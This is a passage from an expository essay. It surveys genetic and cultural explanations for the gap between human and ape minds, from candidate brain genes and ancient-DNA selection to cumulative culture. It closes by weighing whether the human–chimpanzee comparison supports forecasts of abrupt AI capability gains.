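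Most differences probably have no effect on the body or mind. A mutation that makes no difference to survival can still spread to everyone by luck, which biologists call genetic drift. In a population of *N* individuals, there are 2*N* copies of each chromosome. If each copy gains *u* neutral mutations per generation, 2*Nu* appear in total, and each has a 1 in 2*N* chance of eventually replacing all the alternatives. The number of neutral substitutions per generation is therefore

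$$2Nu \times \frac{1}{2N} = u$$

whatever the size of the population. These substitutions need no selective deaths, so Haldane's limit does not apply to them. Motoo Kimura developed the neutral theory of evolution partly because proteins seemed to have changed faster than Haldane's limit allowed. Matheson and colleagues note that newer research attributes a larger share of protein changes to selection, which is another reason to doubt the limit.

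About half of the 35 million single-letter differences should have arisen on the human line. If selection was responsible for only 800 of those, it would account for about one in 20,000. Researchers can therefore learn almost nothing from the total about how many changes mattered, and have to test candidates individually.

### Genes that increase the number of neurons

Many of the best candidates arose by duplication, when a mutation copied part of an existing gene and the copy took on a new role. In *Evolution and cell-type specificity of human-specific genes*, Florio, Heide and colleagues (2018) found 15 genes unique to humans that are especially active in the fetal cortex's progenitor cells, which divide to produce neurons.

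NOTCH2NL is a family of such genes, made from part of an older gene, NOTCH2. These genes delay when progenitors stop multiplying and become neurons. Even a short delay can have a large effect, because one extra round of division can double the number of cells.

Researchers have tested NOTCH2NL by adding and removing it. *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* reports that extra NOTCH2NL increased the number of progenitors in mouse embryos and the number of neurons produced from human stem cells. *Transcriptional Regulators and Human-Specific/Primate-Specific Genes in Neocortical Neurogenesis* reports that human brain organoids without the gene were smaller and their cells matured too early. People who lack some copies can have unusually small heads, and people with extra copies unusually large ones, according to *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development*.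 The human cases are less conclusive than the experiments because the missing or extra DNA also contains other genes.

NOTCH2NL also acts together with a neighbouring gene, NBPF14. Eşiyok, Liutikaite and colleagues (2025), in *A dyad of human-specific NBPF14 and NOTCH2NLB orchestrates cortical progenitor abundance*, added genes to the cortex of mouse embryos and to chimpanzee organoids. One NOTCH2NL gene enlarged the original pool of progenitors, while NBPF14 made more of their descendants become basal progenitors, a type that contributes much of the growth of the human cortex. Together, the genes increased the number of basal progenitors without using up the original pool, which suggests that the effect of one genetic change can depend on others.

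Researchers have tested ARHGAP11B, another duplicated gene, in more kinds of animal than most candidate genes. Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues (2018) added it to ferrets (*Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex*). *Human‐specific ARHGAP11B ensures human‐like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* summarizes the other animal experiments.

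| Animal | Effect of adding ARHGAP11B |
|---|---|
| Mouse embryos | more basal progenitors |
| Ferrets | a longer period of neuron production, more neurons in the upper layers of the cortex, and denser neurons after birth |
| Marmoset fetuses | a larger and more folded cortex, with more basal progenitors and upper-layer neurons |
| Mice that grew to adulthood | a larger cortex and better performance on cognitive tests |

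The marmoset result is especially relevant to human evolution because marmosets are primates and the experimenters kept the gene's activity at a natural level. But the animals were fetuses, so the experiment could not show whether they would have thought differently. The adult mice did perform better, which suggests that extra neurons can be useful without the other changes that accompanied them in humans.

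TKTL1 is a more doubtful case. Almost all living people have a version of its protein that differs by one amino acid from the version in Neanderthals and apes. In 2022, Anneline Pinson and colleagues reported that the modern version produced more progenitor cells and neurons than the older one in animal brains and human organoids. They suggested that it helped expand the human frontal lobe.

However, a few living people have the older version. Molz, Lana Alberro and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults*, found 62 of them among about 450,000 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a health database. The five unrelated carriers with available brain scans had frontal lobes of ordinary size and thickness. The gene is on the X chromosome, so men with the older version have no modern copy to compensate. Four of the nine men in the comparison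 of qualifications had a college or university degree.

Five brain scans can't rule out a small effect, and most of the women also had a modern copy. But the results are hard to reconcile with the large effect in the organoids. TKTL1 also changed after our ancestors split from those of Neanderthals, whose braincases were at least as large as ours. This change therefore can't explain most of the brain's growth since the split from chimpanzees.

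Molz and colleagues also looked for older versions of 37 other protein changes that researchers had thought all modern humans shared, and found people carrying the older version for 17. *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes* likewise notes that some variants affecting neurons, once thought universal in humans, vary a great deal in some populations. Lists of "uniquely human" variants therefore depend partly on whose DNA researchers have read.

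### Genes that affect connections and speech

SRGAP2C is a partial copy of a gene that helps connections between neurons mature. *Longer metaphase and fewer chromosome segregation errors in modern human than Neanderthal* mentions earlier experiments in which SRGAP2C changed these connections in mice and improved the animals' learning.

*Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys* describes monkeys with the same human gene. Their neural connections matured more slowly, as they do in humans. The monkeys also had more neurons in the deep layers of the cortex and better hand flexibility, and the region that controls the hand developed differently on the left side. So a gene best known for its effect on connections also affected neuron production and hand movement.

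FOXP2 was once the most famous candidate for a "language gene". People with one damaged copy have severe difficulty with speech, and the human protein differs from the chimpanzee's by two amino acids. In 2005, the Broad Institute announced moderately strong signs of recent selection in the genome region containing FOXP2. But that region also contains CFTR, the gene involved in cystic fibrosis, so the selection was not clearly related to speech.

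In 2018, Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues re-examined the evidence with DNA from a much more diverse group of people and found no sign that a recent change in FOXP2 had swept through the human population. The earlier signal came from the makeup of the original sample, which included few Africans. Neanderthals also had both amino acid changes, so the changes are probably hundreds of thousands of years old. Selection could still have favoured them, but too long ago for this method to detect.

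The human version of FOXP2 changes how mice learn, which shows that the gene, like SRGAP2C in monkeys, has wider effects than its reputation suggests. FOXP2 controls the activity of many other genes and is also active in the lungs and gut. Damage to it can disrupt speech even though the gene is not an instruction for speech.

NOVA1 is a similar case. Its protein helps determine how cells edit the messages they copy from many genes, and nearly all living people have a version that Neanderthals lacked. *What Are the Human-Specific Aspects of Neocortex Development?* reports that human organoids with the older version were smaller and had more dying cells. In *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications* (2025), Yoko Tajima, Robert Darnell and colleagues gave mice the modern version. This changed the calls that pups made when separated from their mothers and the calls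 that adult males made when courting females. The result is evidence that NOVA1 affects vocalization, but mouse calls are mostly innate, while children have to learn speech.

### Regulatory regions that changed fast

Most DNA doesn't code for proteins, but some of it controls when and where genes are active. A mutation in one of these regulatory regions can change a gene's activity in one tissue without affecting others, whereas a mutation that changes the protein itself affects every tissue that uses it. Regulatory changes are therefore a more likely source of specialized adaptations.

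Some regions of the genome stayed almost the same in other animals for tens of millions of years but changed quickly in humans. In 2006, Katherine Pollard and colleagues identified one such region, now called HAR1, which is 118 DNA letters long. Chimpanzees and chickens differ at only two of these letters, while humans and chimpanzees differ at 18. The region is active in the developing human cortex.

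In 2015, Lomax Boyd, Debra Silver and colleagues tested another regulatory region, which controls a gene involved in cell division. They gave some mouse embryos the human version and others the chimpanzee version. The cortex grew about 12% larger with the human version because the progenitor cells divided faster. So a change in one regulatory region can have a broad effect on the brain.

Other genetic changes may have narrower effects. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* identified 3,268 regions that changed unusually fast on the human line. Some are in ADCYAP1, a gene that is less active in certain neurons of the human motor cortex than in the same neurons of macaques. The gene is also less active in the neurons that songbirds use to produce learned songs. This resemblance suggests a change that helped with learning to vocalize, though nobody has shown that it gave humans speech.

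Rapid change does not prove that a region is useful either, because the 3,268 regions include many that mutate easily, and the method cannot distinguish these from regions changed by selection. Moriano and Boeckx (2020), in *Modern human changes in regulatory regions implicated in cortical development*, looked for more recent changes and found 212 genes with regulatory regions that are active early in the development of the cortex and differ between modern humans and both Neanderthals and Denisovans, another extinct group. These are also candidates, and most still need to be tested in experiments.

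### Selection in the last ten thousand years

Researchers can use ancient DNA to track how genetic variants became more or less common. In *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) analysed DNA from 15,836 ancient people from Europe and the Near East. They looked for variants whose frequency consistently rose or consistently fell across different times and places, after allowing for migration and mixing between populations. They found 479 places in the genome where the probability of selection was above 99%, and estimated that there were thousands more.

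The typical advantage at these places in the genome, excluding one group of immune genes, was 0.86% per generation. At that rate, a variant would rise from 1% to about 24% of the population in 400 generations, or 10,000 years. Most of these variants have not replaced all the alternatives, so they are not completed substitutions.

They still bear on Haldane's limit. Suppose 400 variants each have an advantage of 0.86%, and half the population has each one. By Haldane's method, the cost per generation is

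$$400 \times 0.0086 \times 0.5 \approx 1.7$$

selective deaths per member of the population, 17 times what he thought possible. The true figure may be lower, since selection on some variants weakened or reversed over time. But either selection accounted for far more deaths than Haldane assumed, or single deaths counted towards several variants, or both.

The clearest signals involved immunity. David Reich, a senior member of the team, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution* that behavioural traits depend on very many genes with weak effects, which are hard to detect one at a time. For these traits, Akbari and colleagues used polygenic scores, which add up a person's variants, weighting each by its association with the trait in people today.

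| Trait in people today | Change in its polygenic score over 10,000 years (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Household income | +1.12 |
| Intelligence test scores | +0.74 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 |
| Body fat percentage | −1.04 |

Most of the rise in the first three scores happened more than 2,000 years ago. The researchers had to remove between 449 and 1,056 places in the genome from the analysis before these signals disappeared. They found no corresponding change in the score for brain volume. The schooling score also rose when they used weights from East Asian studies, so the increase is unlikely to have come from uncorrected mixing among West Eurasian populations. Evidence from comparisons within families was weaker.

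These results do not show that people became more intelligent by 0.74 standard deviations. A polygenic score is only a predictor, and Akbari and colleagues calculated its weights from people in industrial societies. In the Bronze Age there were no intelligence tests, and hardly anyone went to school. Many of the variants that raise the three scores also lower the risk of traits connected with type 2 diabetes, so selection may have favoured a healthier metabolism and changed the intelligence score as a side effect. The researchers could not identify what selection had favoured.

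The study also covers only one part of the world, in a period long after humans had language and complex tools. Reich told The Debrief that ancient DNA can't be used to study the period he considers most important in human evolution, between one and two million years ago. The study is therefore better evidence about how fast selection can work on many variants than about what separated humans from apes.

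### From a gene to a mental ability

The candidate genes make a single decisive mutation unlikely. Several separate changes increase the number of neurons, and others affect connections, vocalization or the timing of development. Having many genetic causes does not favour many specialized mental mechanisms over a general one. ARHGAP11B, SRGAP2C and FOXP2 each improved learning in mice. *The Control of Cortical Folding* adds SERPINA3, a gene that became active in human progenitors but not in mouse progenitors. Mice with the human gene had more neurons and better learning and memory. If these results carry over to humans, many genetic changes each contributed to a general capacity.

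Results from mice with an added gene may not carry over to humans. Researchers often make the gene more active than it would naturally be. Mice also have little use for some human abilities, so tests on them are more likely to detect improvements in learning than in grammar. Organoids avoid the difference in species, but they have no behaviour to test.

Genetics can therefore show that human evolution included both growth and more specific changes, such as the one in ADCYAP1, but not yet how much each contributed to the difference between human and ape minds. A gene active in many tissues does not correspond to a single mental ability, and each ability depends on thousands of genes. Even a complete list of the changes that selection favoured would not show whether they improved one general capacity or several specialized ones, because that depends on how they affected the developing brain.

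## Culture as a cause of the human leap

Proponents of the cultural explanation think much of the difference between humans and apes lies in what individuals learn from others, whereas researchers who compare brains and genes look for it inside individuals. A human child can learn what thousands of generations have discovered, while a chimpanzee has to work out most things for itself.

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, but deny that this is enough to explain how people came to live in almost every habitat on land.

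### Explorers who starved among well-fed people

Henrich (2016), in *The Secret of Our Success*, uses stranded European explorers to show that intelligence achieves little without local knowledge. In 1861, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior, where the Yandruwandha people lived. The explorers had seen local people make bread from nardoo, an aquatic fern, so they ate it too. But nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. According to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, the Yandruwandha roasted the spores, ground the flour with water and exposed the cakes to ash, and each step made the food less toxic. Burke and Wills died despite eating their fill, while King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

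The British explorer John Franklin sailed for the Arctic in 1845 with two ships and a three-year supply of food. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for centuries, and their name for the main harbour means "lots of fat". In 1903, the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen came to the same island and spent two winters there. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

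Franklin's men had the same kind of brain as the Netsilik, so their deaths are good evidence that a human brain alone is not enough to survive in the Arctic. They are weaker evidence that brains matter little, because the men were ill and 129 people would have been hard to feed even with Inuit skills. Amundsen's success also suggests that brains matter, since no chimpanzee could have learned so much from the Netsilik in two winters.

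### Techniques that nobody needs to understand

Manioc, also called cassava, is a root that feeds many people in the tropics, but bitter varieties release cyanide. In the Colombian Amazon, Tukanoan women scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, fibre and starch. They boil the liquid into a drink, but leave the rest for two more days before baking it. The work takes about a quarter of their day.

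Someone who tried to simplify the procedure would probably get it wrong. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, which reprints Henrich's account, explains that boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate sickness. The remaining cyanide can cause paralysis and other illnesses, but only after years, so a woman who dropped the other steps would save time and see no harm at first. Henrich argues that people kept the full method by copying healthy and successful families, without knowing why it worked.

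Nobody recorded how the Tukanoans developed their method, so this history is a reconstruction, but laboratory experiments show that such a process is possible. In one, successive participants made a wheel run faster without coming to understand the physics. Reasoning also helps. In an experiment reported in *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015), people and computer-controlled learners built virtual objects. Human reasoning contributed a good deal to innovation, although groups produced more complex objects than any isolated person could in the same time.

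### Losing skills without losing intelligence

If a population holds knowledge collectively, it should be able to lose that knowledge while its members stay as intelligent as before. The best-documented case is that of the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of the older people who knew how to make things. For about 40 years, the survivors had no kayaks, fishing spears or bows, and their numbers fell. They remembered that these tools had existed but could not recreate them. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and reintroduced the tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and the population grew.

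Henrich describes a slower loss in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the roughly 4,000 Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal people across the strait in Victoria had nearly all of these and hundreds more. Henrich thinks the Tasmanians lost tools because their small, isolated population had too few experts to learn from. This case is less clear than the Polar Inuit case, because the environment also changed and some of the missing tools may have become less useful.

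An experiment by Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich avoids that problem. A hundred people, divided into ten successive "generations", had to reproduce a picture with complicated image-editing software. Some could learn from one member of the previous generation, and others could learn from five. By the tenth generation, everyone who could learn from five people did better than everyone who could learn from one. The participants were similar, so the difference came from how many people they could learn from.

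### The long delay before farming and cities

The oldest fossils usually classified as modern humans are about 300,000 years old. Most of the achievements that seem to separate us from apes came much later. The dates for tools and art in this table are from *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture* (Lewis and Laland, 2012).

| Evidence | Approximate age (years) |
|---|---|
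| Use of stone flakes | 3.4 million |
| Hand axes | 1.8 million |
| Wooden spears and dwellings with hearths | 300,000 |
| Barbed bone points, shell ornaments and abstract art | 65,000–90,000 |
| Elaborate standardized toolkits | 35,000–45,000 |
| Farming | 12,000 |
| Cities and writing | 5,000–6,000 |

Modern humans lived without farms for about 96% of their history. Later genetic changes can't explain much of this delay. People reached Australia by 45,000 years ago, and their descendants had little contact with the societies that invented writing and algebra, yet Aboriginal children can learn both. The inherited ability to learn them must have existed long before anyone invented either.

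Cultural change is also fast enough to explain the human leap. *The cultural evolution of technology* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich) describes a study that compared 573 changes in objects such as pots and stone points with changes in fossil bones and teeth. The objects changed about 50 times as fast per generation.

But the delay does not show that accumulated knowledge alone determined the timing. Farming began independently in several regions after the last ice age, so a warmer and steadier climate probably helped. The delay also doesn't explain why early modern humans could accumulate knowledge when chimpanzees could not, because it concerns the difference between early modern humans and people today.

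### How slightly better copying can have large effects

One possible answer is that our ancestors became a little better at copying. Suppose one person invents a skill and teaches it to a second, who teaches it to a third, and so on. If each attempt to copy succeeds with probability *p*, the skill reaches the second person with probability *p*, the third with probability *p*², and so on. The expected number of people in the chain, including the inventor, is

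$$1 + p + p^2 + p^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-p}$$

Now suppose that one person in 15 improves the skill, and that each improvement starts a chain of its own.

| Copying success *p* | Expected length of the chain | Average number of improvements per chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1.33 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 6.67 |

Raising *p* from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the length of the chain. Each improvement then leads on average to more than one further improvement, instead of fewer than one, so a series that would eventually have died out can continue indefinitely. A small change in individuals could therefore separate a species with a few simple traditions from one whose technology keeps improving.

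The chain has only one learner at each link, which exaggerates the importance of accuracy. If everyone teaches two people, a simple skill will spread whenever *p* is above one half, so 0.90 and 0.95 are both enough. But the difference matters for complicated skills. A skill with ten steps, each copied correctly 90% of the time, has only a 35% chance of being copied intact. Each expert who teaches two people then produces 0.7 new experts on average, and the skill disappears. At 95% per step, the chance rises to 60% and each expert produces 1.2 new ones, so the skill spreads.

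The calculation also leaves out people who correct a mistake, reinvent a lost skill or choose the best teacher. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, rough copying is enough to improve simple tools when a learner can work out how to make a tool by looking at it.

Lewis and Laland used a more detailed simulation. Each group began with two basic cultural traits out of a possible ten. At each of 5,000 steps, the group invented another basic trait, combined two traits, modified one or lost one. The rate of loss represented copying accuracy, since accurately copied skills last longer. Culture built up only if losses made up no more than half of all events, and it became much richer when losses fell from 50% to 40%.

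This threshold follows largely from the design of the simulation. Almost every step adds or removes one trait, so if a fraction *L* of steps are losses, the number of traits changes on average by

$$(1-L) - L = 1 - 2L$$

per step. At 60% losses the collection shrinks, and at 40% it gains about 1,000 traits in 5,000 steps. Lewis and Laland also ran simulations in which the rates varied independently, and loss still had the largest effect. Among the creative processes in the main simulations, combining traits mattered most and inventing new basic ones hardly mattered. But the simulation did not allow anyone to invent a complex trait from scratch.

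Lewis and Laland acknowledge that nobody had measured typical copying accuracy in any species, so we can't tell whether chimpanzees are just below a threshold or far from it.

Few species copy others accurately, which is puzzling if the ability is so useful. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes a simulation that suggests an answer. Larger brains and greater reliance on social learning evolved under many conditions once copying accuracy passed 85%, provided most individuals already learned from others. If most learned alone, accuracy had to be close to 100%, because a good copier gains little when nobody nearby knows anything worth copying. The researchers deliberately set conditions against social learning, so the exact thresholds mean little, but the first steps towards cumulative culture may be the hardest.

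### Specialized abilities that people learn

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes extends the cultural explanation from knowledge to the mental mechanisms people use to acquire it. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (2019), she argues that language, imitation and mindreading (the ability to attribute thoughts and feelings to others) are "cognitive gadgets", specialized mechanisms that children build through social interaction using general learning processes. She compares them to reading, which has its own brain circuits even though people have to learn it.

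Imitation is a good test because many psychologists thought that newborns could do it. The review *Faces and Voices Processing in Human and Primate Brains* reports serious doubts about the methods behind that claim. In *Human Toddlers' Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors Provide No Evidence*, Jones (2012) asked 160 children aged one to two and a half to copy two simple movements. An adult bent her arm and then moved her elbow sideways to hit a cup, and did this 18 times. Almost no child under two copied either movement. Younger children instead tended to reproduce the result, as researchers have often said chimpanzees do.

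If imitation were an inherited mechanism that works from birth, one-year-olds should have been able to copy movements they could already make. The late start of imitation doesn't prove that it is learned, though, because puberty starts much later and depends heavily on genes.

Differences in reading ability are partly genetic, because genes that affect vision, memory or attention can make reading easier without having evolved for it. It is therefore a weak objection to Heyes that differences in imitation and mindreading are partly genetic too, as some critics argue using evidence from twins. Sperber (2019), in *Instinct or gadget*, makes a better objection, that Heyes says little about what genes contribute to the development of these mechanisms. Reading may be a poor model for language, because children everywhere learn to talk without formal lessons, whereas many never learn to read unless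 taught.

Heyes proposes asking whether a child's surroundings contain enough information to build a specialized mechanism. If they don't, genes must supply some of that information. By this test, the ability of three- and four-year-olds to detect cheaters is not clearly inherited, because children of that age have had plenty of experience with sharing and broken promises. The same is true of the social skills on which toddlers outscored apes. Finding a specialized mechanism in an adult, or even in a young child, therefore doesn't show that natural selection built it.

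### Culture in chimpanzees, bumblebees and pigeons

Chimpanzees have many local traditions. Researchers counted 39 behaviours, including tool use and grooming, that are common in some groups and absent in others for no obvious ecological reason. Some techniques for cracking nuts or extracting honey look like elaborations of simpler ones. But *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* notes that researchers infer this from differences between groups, since nobody watched the techniques develop.

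In experiments, chimpanzees can learn better techniques from one another. Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2013), in *Basis for Cumulative Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees*, gave them a tube for getting juice through a small hole. Some dipped the tube and licked it, while others used it as a straw, which was much more efficient. Chimpanzees that dipped could learn to suck by watching. However, chimpanzees often stick with a method they know. In *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes*, most kept using a laborious method after seeing a faster one, and switched only when the researchers made the old method much less efficient.

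In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) tested whether animals can learn something they could not have invented. They gave two groups of chimpanzees a puzzle box that required several steps, and none solved it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the solution.

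Alice Bridges and colleagues reported a similar result for bumblebees in the same year. To get sugar from a box, a bee had to push one tab out of the way and then push another. Bees left alone with the box did not solve it. The researchers trained demonstrators by temporarily adding a reward for the first step, and some untrained bees then learned the whole sequence from them without that extra reward.

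These experiments show that humans are not the only animals that can learn from others what they could not work out alone, at least if "could not" means failing within the time available. People had to supply the original solution, so the experiments do not show that chimpanzees or bees would develop such techniques in nature. These animals may have as much trouble producing improvements worth copying as they do copying them.

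Improvements can also accumulate with very little thought. When researchers repeatedly replace one member of a pair of homing pigeons with an inexperienced bird, the pairs' routes gradually become more direct. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* reproduces this with simulated birds without sophisticated communication or reasoning. But a route can't become shorter than a straight line, so this kind of improvement has to stop.

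Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that other species also have cumulative cultural change and accurate transmission, but that their cultures eventually run into constraints. Human culture can apparently keep producing new kinds of things, and this difference is central to their explanation of human success. Lewis and Laland's finding about combinations suggests one reason for it. Ten tools can form 45 pairs, and if people can combine those pairs again, the possibilities never run out. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that open-ended culture may need demanding abilities such as inventing goals, combining ideas and reasoning by analogy.

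However, observers see a culture for a limited time, so they can't easily tell whether it is open-ended. Human ancestors made hand axes for more than a million years with fairly modest changes. An observer halfway through that period might have concluded that their culture had reached its limit. Open-endedness could therefore have developed gradually, or depended on population size as well as on individual minds.

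### Why a human upbringing does not make an ape human

The strongest objection to a purely cultural explanation is that apes can grow up surrounded by human culture without absorbing much of it. In the late 1940s, Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home. After years of teaching, she could say about four words. Speech is an unfair test, because apes have poor control of their voices. Apes that use symbols have done much better, but even they have not acquired anything like the language, mathematics or technology of the people around them.

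Upbringing does make a difference. The bonobo Kanzi, who grew up with people, learned to make and use stone flakes after they showed him how. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make*, four sanctuary chimpanzees failed to learn this in six conditions, including full demonstrations. The sample was tiny, and Kanzi also differed from the chimpanzees in species and training. Still, no ape raised among people has gained a child's ability to keep learning, so humans must have inherited something that apes lack or have less of.

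Cantlon and Piantadosi would attribute the human leap mainly to information capacity, and Herrmann and colleagues to a set of special skills for learning from people. Heyes is closer to Cantlon and Piantadosi, since she thinks genetic evolution improved learning and self-control in all domains. But she adds that it also made us friendlier and more interested in faces and voices, which gives children more to learn from. Henrich thinks culture and genes changed together. In his account, as useful knowledge accumulated, selection favoured larger brains that could store it, along with tendencies to copy people who are skilled, successful or respected.

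Dogs grow up in human homes and pay close attention to us, but they learn very little of our culture. This suggests that an interest in people is not enough to learn it, so a child's greater capacity for learning must matter too. But capacity alone does not easily explain why apes are worse than children at following a gaze.

A better test would compare what children and human-raised apes learn from people with what they learn by exploring alone. If humans inherited only a special ability to learn from others, the gap between children and apes should nearly disappear when there is nobody to copy, but if they inherited a larger general capacity, it should remain. Children learn the oddity task much faster, even though nobody demonstrates the answer. This supports a general difference, though years of language and games may have helped them.

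## From human evolution to AI forecasts, premise by premise

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, began a long online debate about how abruptly AI would overtake humans. The posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote later became a book, along with a transcript of a debate they held in person in 2011. They kept returning to the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, and forecasters still argue about it. Few people set the argument out in full, but it goes roughly like this:

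1. Human abilities of many kinds rose together, and fast by the standards of evolution.
2. A small, mostly general change caused the rise.
3. AI development can come upon a similar change.
4. AI may therefore become general in many domains at once, and abruptly.

The last statement is the conclusion, and the argument for it needs all three premises. If each premise independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is only about 51%. The conclusion could also be true for reasons unrelated to apes.

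### How fast human abilities rose

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, defends the first premise by comparing stretches of evolutionary time. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first animals to *Homo erectus*, but less than two million more to produce people who program computers with brains that evolved for making bows and arrows. He sees no sign that progress became harder, and thinks brain size, tools and campfires all suggest a steady or slightly accelerating rise.

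Yudkowsky argues that if each improvement had been much harder than the last, other species would have had time to nearly catch up. Millions of species are poisonous, for example, and none has left the others far behind. But humans had close rivals until the Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, so our present isolation is weak evidence of how hard each step was.

Selection on brains probably also became stronger as hominins came to depend on them more, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. Steady progress could then hide the fact that each improvement was harder to find. He replies that improvements can't have become nearly worthless, because natural selection would have failed to spread them. A new mutation with a small advantage *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading to a whole population of *N* individuals. If it does spread, this takes about

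$$\frac{2 \ln N}{s}$$

generations. In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage needs 875 generations. One with a 0.01% advantage needs about 262,000, which is longer than the whole period since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

This lower limit is useful, but it applies to reproductive success rather than to ability. A tiny gain in ability could bring a large gain in offspring if, for instance, everyone preferred the cleverest mates. Selection can also change a trait by making many common variants slightly more common, without spreading any of them to everyone.

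Magnus Vinding, a philosopher, argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) that the first premise puts the leap in the wrong place. He points out that science and advanced technology separate people today from the first humans, rather than the first humans from chimpanzees, as the long delay before farming and writing suggests. The abilities we can observe therefore did not rise together, or when the brain grew. The capacity to learn them may have risen fast, but nobody knows when that happened.

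### Larger brains or better algorithms

Some forecasters defend the second premise by pointing out that natural selection had little time, though this is much stronger evidence against complex new mechanisms than against many small modifications. Others rely on the similarity between human and ape brains, but they disagree about whether the decisive change was in the brain's size or in how it works.

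Jacob Cannell, who runs a cloud computing company, is a leading proponent of the view that brain size explains human intelligence. His essay "The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine" (2015) argues that the brain is a general-purpose learning system and not a patchwork of modules programmed by genes, according to *A Decade Later* (2025), a post by his company. Cannell regards the human brain as a primate brain scaled up about four times. The writer Gwern Branwen applied the same comparison to AI in "The Scaling Hypothesis" (2020), arguing that powerful neural networks are scaled-up weak ones, much as human brains are scaled-up primate brains. If they are right, larger models should gain many abilities that no one designed.

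The neuron counts support this view of the brain, but they don't explain why the leap came when it did. A chimpanzee's brain is 4.8 times as heavy as a rhesus monkey's, and a human's is only 3.3 times as heavy as a chimpanzee's. Yet the larger increase, from monkey to ape, produced nothing like science. So if scale was enough, its effects must depend on a threshold, or on something like culture that multiplies small differences between individuals.

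We also can't use the analogy to locate an AI threshold. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. An unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. By that estimate, parameters increased 1,200-fold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which is about five fourfold increases. A parameter is not a neuron, and these models also differed in their training data, so we can't say which of the five increases, if any, corresponds to the one that separated humans from chimpanzees.

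Yudkowsky's 2013 report takes the opposite position. He puts human brains at about four times the size of chimpanzee brains but says we can learn very little from this, because most of the difference is "almost certainly algorithmic". Evolution can change an organ's size quickly, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus* had been enough to produce a human, he argues, humans would have evolved much sooner.

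Human brain volume grew from 446 to 1,330 millilitres over about three million years, or roughly 0.0009% per generation. That is slow, since breeders have produced much larger changes in guppies within a few generations. The slow growth shows that a much larger brain had no net advantage earlier, but the reason may have been its drawbacks. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and large heads make birth difficult.

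Yudkowsky also has an economic argument. When lamps become more efficient, people may spend more on lighting, because each unit of electricity produces more light. Similarly, if a mutation let a brain do the same work with less energy, but further thinking were of little use, selection would favor a smaller brain that used less energy. Hominin brains grew, so Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms had made additional neurons more valuable. This could have created a feedback loop in which larger brains also made further improvements to the algorithms more valuable.

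Better algorithms are only one possible cause of brain growth, though. Cooking could have made energy easier to obtain, and accumulated knowledge could have made the capacity to store it more valuable, as Henrich proposes. Brain growth is good evidence that the benefits of a larger brain rose relative to its drawbacks, but it doesn't show why.

The two accounts lead to different forecasts.

| | If scale was enough | If better algorithms mattered more |
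|---|---|---|
| What developers need | more computing power and data | new insights |
| Advance warning | outsiders can count chips and test smaller models | an insight may work on computers that already exist |
| How ability rises | with each enlargement, and abruptly only if there is a threshold | possibly in one jump |
| Who could be first | whoever can afford the largest system | possibly a small team |

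Yudkowsky therefore wrote in 2013 that predicting AI from the growth of computing power alone seemed "entirely pointless". In a later conversation with Ngo, he accepted that GPT-3 was some evidence for the scaling view. But he still did not believe that the same design would match humans with 300 trillion parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes holds a newer version of the algorithmic view. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expects a different kind of AI to replace today's language models and to need "frighteningly little training compute". He thinks it might take between 0 and 30 person-years of work to get from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent AI of this kind. If he is right, steady progress in language models would be almost no help in predicting when the jump will come.

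AI's recent history fits neither account perfectly. Developers have relied on enormous increases in computing power, which Yudkowsky did not expect to matter much. But they also use the transformer, a network design from 2017, so better algorithms contributed too.

### Culture and accumulated knowledge

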